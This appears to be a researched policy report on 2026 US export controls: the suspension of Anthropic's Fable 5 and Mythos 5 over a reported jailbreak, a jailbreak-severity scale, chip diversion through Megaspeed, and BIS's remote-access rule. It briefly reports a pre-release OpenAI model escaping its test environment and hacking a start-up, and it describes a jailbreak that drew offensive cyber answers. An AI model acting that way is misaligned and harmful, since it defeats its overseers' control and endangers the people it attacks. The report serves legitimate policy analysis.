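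DeButts (2014) thought this completed the account of how companies could lawfully provide software over the internet to users abroad. Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)* called BIS's view literalist. A foreigner can do almost as much with Adobe Photoshop on an American server as with a downloaded copy, but BIS treats only the download as an export. The blog's earlier post, *Once More Unto the Breach* (2011), found the reasoning of the 2009 opinion somewhat at odds with ordinary export principles.

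The 2014 opinion would cover hosted access to Fable almost exactly if a model were only software, but BIS added that "there may be export of technology in this context" and did not say when. A model can return technical information that the user never had, whereas a photo editor returns the user's own picture with changes. The government could rely on that caveat without contradicting the opinion. BIS also wrote in 2009 that any change in the facts might change the result. Still, industry has relied on the three opinions for years, and they were on BIS's website when Lutnick sent his letter. A company reading them would have concluded that it could offer a hosted model to foreigners without a licence.

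### Distillation and dangerous answers

The government has two ways to argue that something controlled does cross the border. One is to cite the risk of distillation. Harvard Law Review expects Commerce to argue that this risk makes access equivalent to release, and considers the argument weak because BIS has said that potential access to technology is not enough to count as release. A rival also needs a very large number of answers to distil a model, so the risk could justify limits on suspicious accounts, but not on a Canadian lawyer who wants a contract summarised.

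Rozenshtein suggests a better argument. The EAR control some equipment and software for cyberattacks, so information necessary for developing or using them could count as technology. If a user in Warsaw asks Fable how to build a controlled hacking tool and the model gives working instructions, Anthropic has transmitted those instructions to Poland, and they may themselves be technology. This argument applies even if the weights never leave the United States.

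This theory is plausible for a small number of answers, but it does not explain the June 12 order. Lutnick did not mention individual answers or any controlled items they would help someone develop. Most of what people asked Fable had nothing to do with hacking, and an answer that repeats published information is generally outside the EAR. An answer that the model has not yet written has also not been released. Rozenshtein thinks a blanket ban would need a preventive justification, namely that Anthropic's safeguards could not be trusted to stop the dangerous answers. The two sides disagreed about that factual claim.

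Following his theory, Commerce could have issued a narrower order that required a licence only for giving foreigners working code that exploits software flaws. Anthropic could have complied by having its classifiers block such answers for everyone. The settlement was fairly similar, since the government lifted its controls after Anthropic trained a classifier to block the behaviour Amazon had reported.

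Another possible authority is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the law behind American sanctions. The Treasury Department has used it to stop Americans from providing some cloud services to Russia, so it covers services more clearly than the EAR do. But it forbids controls on "informational materials", which may include a model's answers, and it has no direct equivalent of the is-informed letter. Harvard Law Review describes it as an even weaker legal basis.

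Under the existing rules, hosted access is probably not an export of the model, though a few of the model's answers may be exports of technology. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026, apparently because it thought the law needed changing. The order had a much stronger legal basis where it applied to Anthropic's foreign staff who worked directly with the weights.

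### The Legion lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, an American company that makes litigation software, sued the government on June 23, as The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026) reported. Legion had employees in Canada and had built its product on Fable 5. It claimed a contractual right to use the model, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Legion asked a federal court in Washington to vacate the order, and The Next Web (2026) reported that it planned to seek an injunction against enforcement.

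Legion mainly argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the 2018 Act, partly because hosted access is not a release. It also argued that Fable and its answers are informational materials.

Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, so no judge ruled on it. In Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, one of Legion's lawyers said the case was about whether an agency could "shut off commercial AI infrastructure without warning, without evidence, and without process". *Bernstein* ended in much the same way. An order that lasts 18 days is even harder to test in court, because the developer would rather negotiate and a customer has little reason to keep paying lawyers once the service is back.

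### Who reviewed the decision

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the June 12 letter had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one, according to S&P Global (2026). He said that an is-informed letter, unlike a licence, does not require formal approval from the Departments of State, Defense and Energy. The four House members who had asked about emerging technologies had cited a process set out in the statute, not in the rules on is-informed letters, so his explanation does not fully answer their question.

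Kessler denied that the decision rested on a phone call. He would not confirm a report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House. When a member asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that assessing models was the job of CAISI, another part of the department.

It makes sense that BIS can act alone in an emergency, since a dangerous model might do harm while four departments confer. But that does not explain why other departments should have no formal say once the order is in force. With an automatic review after a week, for example, the government could still have stopped a release immediately, but it would have had to defend the shutdown soon afterwards.

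The lack of review also made it easier to suspect the government's motives. Earlier in 2026 Anthropic had refused to let the armed forces use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Defense Department had labelled it a supply-chain risk. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with comparable cyber abilities. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic. This does not prove that Lutnick acted out of hostility, and the administration lifted the order fairly quickly, but published criteria would have made the suspicion easier to test.

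### OpenAI's staged release

On the day of the partial release, OpenAI gave its new model, GPT-5.6, to a short list of government-approved partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. OpenAI had shown the model to the government beforehand and said it was limiting the release at the government's request. It described the limit as a "short-term step" towards wider availability within weeks, while it worked with officials on a repeatable process. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) also reports that the government asked for the limit.

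OpenAI apparently received no is-informed letter, and the executive order had made this kind of cooperation voluntary. But the company had just seen a competitor lose its best models overnight. When a congressman asked in July how the government could make the next company come forward, Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the executive order's procedure. After the June 12 letter, a developer could still refuse a review, but it had to consider how BIS might respond.

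This gave the government much of what a licensing system would have, but without a public standard or a right of appeal. Axios reported that OpenAI said the reviews were not sustainable.

### Foreign customers, foreign staff and allies

A licence requirement for a hosted model affects many more people than one for closed weights, because few customers ever receive closed weights. The June order cut off every customer at once, foreign and American. It also affected companies that had built products on the models, and those companies' customers.

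The order posed a particular problem for American firms with foreign employees. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), advised developers and their customers to consider internal controls on the nationality of AI users. For an ordinary law firm or hospital, this would mean checking the citizenship of staff before letting them use a chatbot. Companies that handle controlled technology already do such checks, but most businesses have never needed to.

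From June 12, Anthropic's foreign staff needed a licence to work on either model. Rozenshtein warned that this could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government. Two weeks later, Lutnick exempted the foreign staff for Mythos 5, but not for Fable 5, whose safeguards Anthropic was trying to repair. The government could have repeated the staff exemption from the 2025 rule on weights with little downside, unless it suspected someone at Anthropic.

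The shutdown also affected allied governments and companies that were using the models for cyber defence. Axios reported that it weakened allies' cyber capabilities and left them uncertain. The June 26 approval restored Mythos 5 only to American organisations. Even after the government withdrew the controls, Anthropic was still coordinating with it over access for international Glasswing partners. A foreign partner might therefore still have had to wait for Washington's approval, though the law no longer required it.

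It is harder to establish whether any government changed its plans for its own models because of the shutdown, though it gave them a reason to. The order came just before the G7 leaders met in France. Lutnick travelled there with President Trump, and Amodei joined the leaders for lunch. The other G7 governments had just seen that one letter, which neither they nor the company had expected, could cut their countries off from an American model the same evening. Chinese models remained available, including Kimi K2.7, which had reproduced the findings that prompted the order.

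A national model would protect a country from this risk only if it were good enough to replace the American one, and training it would require chips that are mostly also under American controls. A cheaper precaution is to keep a second supplier from another country and test regularly that important systems can switch to it. Open-weight models offer similar protection, since nobody else can switch off a copy that a government runs on its own machines.

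### Attempts at a repeatable process

Anthropic wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models, but through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". When the controls ended, it made voluntary commitments instead. It promised to give designated government partners earlier access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. It also promised to report serious jailbreaks quickly and to provide staff and computing power for joint research.

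With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, Anthropic began to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The first version had four criteria:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond what existing tools can do
- **Breadth:** how many different offensive tasks it works for
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little effort it takes to turn into an attack
- **Discoverability:** how easily someone else can obtain the technique

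Amazon's jailbreak would score low on the first criterion if Anthropic's tests are right, and probably low on the second. It might score higher on the third, because it consisted largely of asking the model to read code and fix it. The overall score depends on how the criteria are combined, which Anthropic had not yet specified. A scale like this would still have helped in June, because the two sides could have argued about a number instead of whether the bypass was "narrow" or a "cyber weapon". The government would need its own testers to apply the scale, since developers have an interest in low scores.

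Mayer Brown suggested that BIS could regulate openly by identifying the technical features that make a model worrying and putting models with those features into 0Y521, its temporary category for new kinds of item. Every developer would then know whether its next model needed a licence. BIS would still have to decide whether hosted access is an export, because a classification covers the item and not the service.

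In late July, after a pre-release OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked a technology start-up, two congressmen introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026). The bill would give the government a more direct, statutory power to shut models down. One of its sponsors, Ted Lieu, had also signed the June letter to Lutnick. The power would not depend on whether the user was foreign. A user's nationality had little to do with the danger in June, since an American criminal could have used the same jailbreak.

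Kessler told the House committee that he expected more rules on the release of frontier models, and that the June 2 executive order was the framework for the time being. In November BIS (2026) issued a rule on remote access, but it covered advanced chips and servers, and it removed the 2025 entry for model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Apparently no binding procedure yet existed for reviewing new models before release, and BIS could still send a developer another letter like the one of June 12.

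## Chinese firms' access to restricted chips through other countries

A chipmaker cannot switch off chips it has sold, whereas Anthropic could switch off its two models in an evening because they ran on servers it controlled. To keep advanced chips from Chinese companies, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) therefore relies on sellers to check their customers and on investigators to find what the sellers miss.

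Chinese companies have gained access to restricted chips in two ways. Smugglers ship chips to China without a licence, often through a country whose companies can buy them freely. This has been illegal since the controls began in October 2022. Some firms instead keep the chips in a third country and rent them to Chinese customers over the internet. It is much less clear whether renting them this way was legal before BIS regulated it in November 2026.

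US investigators suspect Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, of diverting chips to China, but nobody has publicly proved this. The evidence that it rented chips to the Chinese technology company Alibaba is much stronger.

### Megaspeed's purchases

Megaspeed began in 2015 as 7Road International and took its present name in 2023, according to AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026). Its assets rose from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024. It made a loss that year on revenue of $294 million, so most of the money for its chips must have come from elsewhere.

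Estimates of Megaspeed's purchases grew as journalists found more records. The New York Times used a trade database to trace nearly $2 billion worth of Nvidia products to the company's Malaysian subsidiary. According to World Trade Scanner's repost of the investigation, *Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*, Megaspeed had split off from a Chinese gaming company. Crypto News Navigator reported that Bloomberg later searched Malaysian and Indonesian customs records and found at least $4.6 billion worth of imports by November 2025, covering 136,000 chips. That is about $34,000 a chip, a plausible price for a leading chip and its share of a server.

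Most of the chips in the first investigation came from the American subsidiary of a Chinese company that Washington had sanctioned for supplying China's armed forces. Senator Tom Cotton, relying on the same investigation, identified the parent company as Inspur in a letter to the Commerce Department (Cotton 2025). The Entity List did not automatically cover a listed company's subsidiaries. In September 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule extending the list to companies at least half owned by listed firms, but suspended it six weeks later. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension until January 10, 2027. The rule might not have stopped these purchases, because Nvidia's sale to a company inside the United States is not an export.

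### What investigators had established

The suspicion of smuggling rests mainly on Bloomberg's finding, reported by Tom's Hardware, that Megaspeed had imported more hardware than its declared data-centre capacity seemed to account for. Running 136,000 H100s takes roughly 200 megawatts, so comparing import records with the power supply can reveal that chips may be missing. Cotton added that US officials had found controlled chips still in their boxes at a Malaysian data centre. Boxed chips may be awaiting either shipment to China or installation.

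Nvidia replied that it had inspected Megaspeed's data centres several times and accounted for all the chips. Thairath Online reported that Bloomberg had found no clear evidence of illegal transfers to China.

Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company with an ultimate parent in China, wherever the company itself is. The Bureau of Industry and Security restated this rule in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). If Megaspeed had such a parent, selling it advanced chips without a licence would have been illegal even if every chip stayed in Malaysia.

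Business filings name Swiftdata, another Singapore company, as Megaspeed's sole owner and list two Singapore citizens as the officers of both companies. Tom's Hardware reported that The New York Times had traced the ownership to shell firms run from Shanghai. C4ADS (2026), a research group that studies illicit networks, wrote that the ultimate owners "may have ties" to China. Nvidia says Megaspeed has no Chinese shareholders. No government has published a finding on its ownership, and a Chinese individual who controlled the company would not necessarily count as a parent company.

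The official investigations started well before the press reports. The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) gave this account in a joint statement:

- **2024:** Commerce opened an investigation after noticing suspicious activity.
- **May 2025:** Its investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed.
- **June 2025:** Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. BIS agents and Singaporean officers inspected the company and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang.
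- **After the inspection:** The Justice Department took over the criminal investigation.

The departments published this on November 16, 2026, days after Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive following scrutiny of his ties to Alice Huang. He returned later that month. The departments did not say that Megaspeed had diverted any chips.

Singapore had been running its own investigation since February 2025. Police and customs officers suspected that Megaspeed and several other companies had made false declarations when they bought servers, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). The servers went through Singapore to Malaysia, and the police wanted to know whether they had gone any further. In February 2026 the police concluded that they had insufficient evidence that Alice Huang had committed an offence. They gave her a warning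 and barred her from returning to Singapore because they judged that she had knowingly played down her role in the company. The investigation of Megaspeed continued.

On November 23, 2026, BIS added Megaspeed, five related companies and Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary, Apex Enterprise Solutions, to the Entity List. Suppliers now need a licence to send them anything subject to US export rules, and BIS reviews applications with a presumption of denial. BIS cited a "significant risk" of involvement in diversion but did not say in the rule that a diversion took place, as Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out. No criminal charges against Megaspeed were public by then.

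Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. In November 2026 it said it had cooperated with US inspections and hired an American law firm to count its chips and check its compliance, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). The count could settle whether the chips are there now, provided the firm compares serial numbers with Nvidia's sales records and publishes the result.

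In October 2025, four months after it stopped selling to Megaspeed, Nvidia was still saying publicly that its checks showed no signs of diversion. This is consistent with the halt in sales, which may have been a precaution, but investors and officials who heard only the public statement would have got too favourable a picture. A June 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee argued that recent smuggling prosecutions raised serious questions about Nvidia's compliance practices.

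### Renting chips to Alibaba

Chinese companies could not buy Nvidia's best chips for their subsidiaries in Malaysia without a licence, but BIS had concluded in 2009 that providing computing power is a service, not an export. On that reading, a company in Malaysia could lawfully buy the chips and rent them to a customer in Hangzhou, who could train a model on them and transfer the weights to China. Nvidia said the export rules allowed Megaspeed's cloud services. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) described remote access as a loophole, which also implies that it was legal.

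Remote service could still be unlawful in two cases. In May 2025 BIS warned providers that they might need a licence if they knew a Chinese customer would train a model for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The second case, according to the New York Times investigation, was a provider acting on behalf of a Chinese company. If Alibaba had in effect bought the chips and put them in Megaspeed's name, a prosecutor could argue that Alibaba was the real recipient and that the seller had needed a licence.

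Alibaba's payments give that argument some support. Reuters reviewed internal records that show billions of dollars in refundable deposits from Apex, as well as agreements for Nvidia Blackwell systems and computing capacity through 2028, according to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026). Apex also had a financial agreement with Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary that used IT equipment as security, according to Radar Digital's *US adds Alibaba unit and Megaspeed to Entity List* (2026).

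These are also ordinary terms for a large rental. Data-centre operators often ask customers to pay in advance to fund the hardware, and a customer who has paid billions to a young company will want security. A court would probably look at who controlled the chips, for instance whether Alibaba could decide where they went or take them if Megaspeed failed to deliver. Taking them would presumably have required a separate licence. Alibaba says that Apex has never diverted restricted chips and that the listing is a mistake.

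### The size of each route

Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist made the best-known estimate of smuggling in a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security. They put the number of AI chips smuggled to China in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because researchers have to infer the total from press reports and other indirect evidence.

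Quartz's *Restricted Nvidia AI chips worth $1 billion were reportedly smuggled into China* describes a Financial Times estimate, based on sales documents and interviews, that smugglers moved at least $1 billion worth of chips into China in three months of 2025. At $40,000 a chip, that is 25,000 chips, or a rate of 100,000 a year. C4ADS studied six months of government records and considers its findings almost certainly too low, because it counted only chips that the documents explicitly mentioned.

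Nvidia told the Financial Times that there was no evidence of any diversion, PC Gamer reported. The company also said that a data centre built from smuggled products would fail technically and commercially because Nvidia would not service it. Smuggled chips are less useful without Nvidia's support, but Cotton's letter cites reports of a cottage industry in China that repairs them, which suggests that they are being used.

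Estimates of renting are no firmer. The $13.3 billion in Reuters' records covers contracts, deposits, loans and linked transactions, and about $300 million of it is between Megaspeed's own subsidiaries. The same server can appear in it several times. Alibaba's advance payments are a better guide. Bloomberg found one of up to $474 million to Megaspeed in Singapore's corporate records, and a person familiar with the deals told Reuters that Apex had paid about $4.2 billion to Megaspeed and other companies. If chips rent for $2.50 an hour, the larger sum buys:

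$4,200,000,000 ÷ $2.50 = 1.68 billion chip-hours

1.68 billion ÷ 8,760 hours in a year = about 192,000 chip-years

This is 64,000 chips for three years. The smaller sum pays for 7,200.

| | Period | Chips | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggled to China | 2024 | 10,000 to several hundred thousand | Press reports and indirect evidence |
| Smuggled to China | Three months of 2025 | At least 25,000 | Documents and interviews, at $40,000 a chip |
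| Rented by Alibaba | Three years | 7,200 to 64,000 | Advance payments, at $2.50 an hour |
| Imported by Megaspeed | 2023 to 2025 | 136,000 | Customs records |

The figures for Alibaba exclude rentals by other Chinese customers and assume that Alibaba spent its deposits on rent and did not get them back. Even so, 64,000 H100s on one network could perform 10^26 operations in about 45 days, which is enough to train a model that the 2025 rule on weights would have covered. Smuggled chips are more likely to arrive in small lots at scattered sites, which makes them harder to combine for one large training run. Rented chips may therefore have helped Chinese developers more than the same number of smuggled ones.

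### Two prosecutions

The Commerce and Justice Departments say that since President Trump returned to office, prosecutors have charged 17 people in six investigations into the smuggling of chips worth billions of dollars.

In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner had pleaded guilty, admitting that they had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. At the price Megaspeed paid, $160 million would buy about 4,700 chips. The government also seized more than $50 million in chips and cash.

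In the other, much larger case, prosecutors in March 2026 charged a co-founder of the American server maker Supermicro and two other men with conspiring to divert servers to China through a company in Southeast Asia. The company had bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers, and prosecutors allege that at least $510 million worth went to China within a few weeks in spring 2025. They also allege that the men had non-working replicas displayed for inspectors. If so, even a physical count can fail unless inspectors switch the machines on or check that each one is genuine.

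### What a seller has to know

BIS did not require a licence to export the chips to Malaysia, so officials generally had no application to review when a Malaysian company bought them. The seller broke the law only if it had "knowledge" that the chips were going on to China or to a Chinese company's subsidiary. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) define knowledge to include awareness of a high probability that this would happen, and officials can infer that awareness when someone consciously disregards facts or deliberately avoids learning them.

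Each extra company in the chain makes it harder to prove that a seller knew where the chips would end up. Suppose a chipmaker sells to a server maker, which sells to a distributor in Singapore, which sells to a cloud company in Malaysia. The chipmaker may know only the server maker, and the server maker may have a certificate that the distributor signed honestly. Investigators need records from all four companies, in several countries, to establish who knew what. For a criminal conviction, prosecutors must also convince a jury that the defendant acted wilfully.

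Megaspeed showed several warning signs that BIS tells exporters to look for. It was a new company placing very large orders, and reporters found two employees in its Singapore office who did not know what the company did. A careful seller would have asked about this. But a legitimate start-up that rents space in other companies' data centres may also have a small office and a sudden billion-dollar order, so these signs are stronger grounds for an investigation than for a conviction.

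### BIS's reach abroad

Congress increased BIS's funding from $191 million in fiscal year 2025 to about $235 million in 2026. Megaspeed's known purchases alone cost almost 20 times as much. BIS must use this money to write and enforce the export rules for all dual-use goods, from machine tools to missile parts. In recent years it has had fewer than 600 employees, including about a dozen export control officers abroad. As late as 2025, it reportedly had only one officer for all of Southeast Asia.

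Megaspeed's 136,000 chips would fill 17,000 servers with eight chips each. An officer who checked one server's serial number a minute would need 283 hours, or about seven working weeks, to check them all. BIS therefore has to count a sample or trust someone else's count. In the late 1990s, the Commerce Department fell far behind on its checks when it had only a few hundred computers to inspect.

More officers would help, and they would cost little compared with the chips, but they would still depend on host governments. Singapore cooperated on the June 2025 inspection, but it says it does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls. Its police can act if someone lies to a supplier or to customs, but not merely because a shipment breached American rules. They acted on that basis in an unrelated case, in which Singapore has charged four people with fraud. Malaysia now requires its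 own permits for these chips, which gives its officials a legal reason to ask where the chips are going.

As in the Gulf, counting chips does not show who is using them over the internet. Even accurate customer records may not name the company that benefits, because that company can rent through a subsidiary or a reseller.

Even after BIS became suspicious of Megaspeed, seventeen months passed between the June 2025 inspection and the listing. Megaspeed had reportedly planned to buy another $3.2 billion of Nvidia systems and stopped ordering in July 2025, so Nvidia's decision to stop selling probably did more to stop the purchases than any sanction. BIS had to name seven companies individually because the rule on subsidiaries was still suspended. A new company with the same owners would not be on the list.

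### Checking where a chip is

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and members of the House introduced a similar bill. Within six months of enactment, exported AI chips would have to include a way to verify their location. Exporters would have to tell BIS if they learned that a chip was in an unauthorised location or that someone had tampered with it. Neither house had passed its bill by the beginning of 2026.

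The most practical way to check a chip's location is to time its reply to a trusted server, as BIS suggested in the AI Diffusion Rule. The chip signs its reply with a secret key stored in the hardware, so that another machine cannot answer for it. If a chip in southern Malaysia replies to a server in Singapore within five milliseconds, it is at most 500 kilometres away. A chip on the Chinese island of Hainan, about 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, would take at least 20 milliseconds to reply.

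A slow reply proves much less, because network congestion also causes delay. A chip that never replies may be in China, switched off, or in a data centre that the owner has disconnected for security. The system would therefore clear most honest buyers quickly and give BIS a list of chips to ask about, which would be a large improvement for an agency with so few inspectors.

Running the servers need not cost much. If a government operated 200 of them at $25,000 a year each, the total would be $5 million a year, or $37 a chip even if the system covered only Megaspeed's chips. The larger costs would be the engineering work and any sales American companies lost because customers did not want a chip that reports its location.

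Nvidia objected in August 2025 that building "kill switches" or back doors into chips would create weaknesses for hackers to exploit. Chinese regulators had summoned the company in July to explain whether its H20 chips contained any. The objection is strong against a mechanism that lets someone disable a chip remotely, but weaker against a location check, which only needs the chip to answer a message. A location check still adds some risk, since any new code can contain flaws. Nvidia evidently thought this risk was manageable, because in December 2025 it said it had built optional software that could estimate a chip's location in a similar way.

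Smugglers are unlikely to install optional software, so the bill would mainly help by making the location check compulsory. It would not stop Chinese firms from renting chips in other countries. If Megaspeed's chips are all in Malaysia and Indonesia, as Nvidia says, they would all pass the check.

### Rewards and penalties

People inside a smuggling operation know things that inspectors cannot see, including who the final customer is. Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act in 2025 to pay such people a share of the fines that BIS collects. The Securities and Exchange Commission has a similar programme, which pays 10 to 30 percent of the money it collects in cases with sanctions above $1 million. At those rates, a warehouse manager whose information led to a $100 million fine would receive at least $10 million, which might be enough to justify the risk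 of losing a job. The programme would largely pay for itself, but BIS would need staff to sort good tips from bad ones and a way to keep informants safe in countries where American law does not protect them.

Penalties have already risen. The Commerce and Justice Departments report that export-control fines have increased eighteen-fold compared with the Biden administration. The law allows a civil fine of twice the value of the transaction, which is a strong deterrent on paper. A smuggler who makes a 20 percent profit on each shipment loses money on average if the chance of being caught and fined exceeds 10 percent:

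10% × 2 × value = 20% × value

Fines deter smugglers only if they can pay them. If a shell company's assets are worth a tenth of the shipment, the US Bureau of Industry and Security can seize all of them and the company will still lose less than it earned on the sale, however large the official fine is. Prison sentences can deter people who couldn't pay a fine, but prosecutors must first get custody of the defendant, who may live in a country that will not extradite.

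Suppliers are easier to penalise, since Nvidia and the large server makers have money, US offices and customer records. Congress could require them to make specified checks on every large buyer and fine them for skipping any, even if they knew of no diversion. BIS would then have to prove only that the supplier had skipped a required check, such as visiting the data centre or tracing the owner. Suppliers would probably turn away some honest start-ups in Malaysia and Singapore, because their small offices and sudden large orders resemble Megaspeed's.

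## The November 2026 rule on renting chips to Chinese companies

Until November 2026, a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore needed an American licence to buy an H100 chip but could rent thousands of them from a nearby data centre without a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) closes much of that gap. It is an interim final rule, so it took effect when it was published on November 19, before the public had commented. Comments are open until January 19, 2027.

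The main part of the rule requires a licence for chips going to data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. The rule also adds a licence requirement for most buyers in five countries, tightens the checks on chip factories, and formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the rule but announced that the text was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who said, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." BIS must now interpret definitions it did not draft, several of which are unclear.

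### The licence requirement in section 744.24

The new section 744.24 of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) requires a licence to export, reexport or transfer advanced AI chips with "knowledge" that a data centre will use them to give a significant volume of computing power to certain companies. These are companies that are based, or whose ultimate parent is based, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo (Country Group D:5).

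Perkins Coie listed 22 countries in the group in January 2025, including Russia, Iran, Haiti and Zimbabwe. In practice the rule is mostly about China, since few companies in the other countries are likely to rent chips on this scale.

The rule covers a data centre in Norway in the same way as one in Malaysia. It also covers indirect access, so an operator cannot avoid it by renting to a reseller that it knows will rent to Alibaba. The rule applies to both classes of AI chip in entry 3A090, the computers that contain them, and related software and technology.

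US law does not usually cover a foreign product if its American content is below a minimum level. Morrison Foerster explains that this exemption does not apply to anyone who knows about the prohibited use, including a foreign server maker.

BIS will review applications case by case, which is more lenient than its policy on selling the same chips. Officials would start from a presumption of denial if the Singapore subsidiary applied to buy H200s, but would have no presumption either way if a Singapore data centre applied to rent H200s to it. BIS described the rule as bringing the controls on remote access further into line with those on physical shipments, though the review policies still differ substantially.

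### Counting to 12 million

The rule defines a significant volume as more than 12 million in total processing performance (TPP). An H100 has a TPP of 15,832:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 757.96

A data centre can therefore rent 757 H100s to a Chinese company without a licence under this section, but not 758. Newer chips use up the limit faster:

| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed 12 million |
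|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| Nvidia B200 | About 36,000 | About 334 |
| Nvidia GB300 | At most about 63,300 | 190 or more |

The GB300 figure is again based on the assumption that the chip is equivalent to at most four H100s. Nvidia sells GB300s in racks of 72, so a customer might exceed the threshold with its third rack.

The threshold of 758 H100s is low. Renting that many at $2.50 an hour each costs about $16.6 million a year, and they draw little more than one megawatt. The small-order exception in the AI Diffusion Rule would have let an ordinary buyer in Malaysia acquire more than twice as many chips every year without a licence. Alibaba's advance payments to Megaspeed and other companies would have covered between 9 and 84 times the new threshold.

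At 40 percent utilisation, 758 H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, the level at which the 2025 rule would have controlled a model's weights. But in 90 days they could perform about 2.4 × 10^24, which is enough to train a model with 40 billion active parameters on ten trillion tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^10) × 10^13 = 2.4 × 10^24

That would be a useful model but far from the frontier. BIS probably chose a low number because it wants to limit running models as well as training them. It cites cyber-espionage, weapons design and disinformation, and a trained model can help with all of these using far fewer chips than its training required.

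Because TPP measures speed, the threshold does not depend on how long a customer rents the chips. A customer that rents 800 H100s for a week appears to exceed it, while one that rents 700 for three years does not, though the second customer gets about 137 times as much computing.

### One tenant in two linked data centres

An operator could stay under the limit by spreading a customer's chips over several buildings, so the rule adds up the chips across "linked data centres". These are data centres networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a single whole.

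Suppose a Japanese cloud company has data centres in Tokyo and Osaka. A company in Hangzhou rents 450 H100s in Tokyo and 400 in Osaka, and the operator has no other Chinese customers:

| Arrangement | TPP rented to the tenant | Licence needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Sites not linked | 7,124,400 in Tokyo and 6,332,800 in Osaka | No |
| Sites linked | 13,457,200 | Yes |
| Sites linked, but the tenant gives up 100 chips | 11,874,000 | No |
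| Sites not linked, but the operator replaces the Osaka chips with 400 B200s | 7,124,400 in Tokyo and about 14,400,000 in Osaka | Yes, for Osaka |

The case in the last row could surprise an operator, because the tenant has the same number of chips as before and has signed only an upgrade.

The definition makes some technical sense. Chips in separate, unconnected buildings are of little use for a single large training run, which requires them to exchange results constantly, but they can each run a copy of a finished model. If the Hangzhou company rented 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated operators, it could serve many users with 7,000 chips, and no operator would need a licence. Section 744.24 is therefore likely to restrict training more than everyday use of models, even though BIS is worried about both.

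The rule is harder to apply to an operator with several Chinese tenants. If two unrelated companies in Shenzhen each rent 500 H100s in one building, only their combined total exceeds the threshold. Morrison Foerster describes the limit as applying to access for "companies" from the listed countries, which suggests counting the tenants' chips together. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), describes it as applying to computing power for "an entity", which suggests counting each tenant separately. A cautious operator would use the combined total until BIS says otherwise.

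Shared machines raise a similar problem. Many cloud customers send work to a large pool of chips, and the provider assigns whichever are free. A Chinese customer might use 200 chips on an average day but have access to 5,000. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing power that serves customers from the listed countries. It also says companies should send BIS comments on the threshold and the method of adding up sites.

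### Changes of use and existing rentals

The rule also covers chips that an operator bought for an innocent purpose. If the Tokyo data centre bought 2,000 H100s for Japanese customers and a year later decides to rent 1,000 of them to the company in Hangzhou, the operator needs a licence first, whether or not it took part in the original export.

BIS requires operators that already had such customers on November 19 to obtain a licence within 90 days, by February 17, 2027, if they want to continue the service, or "face future export restrictions".

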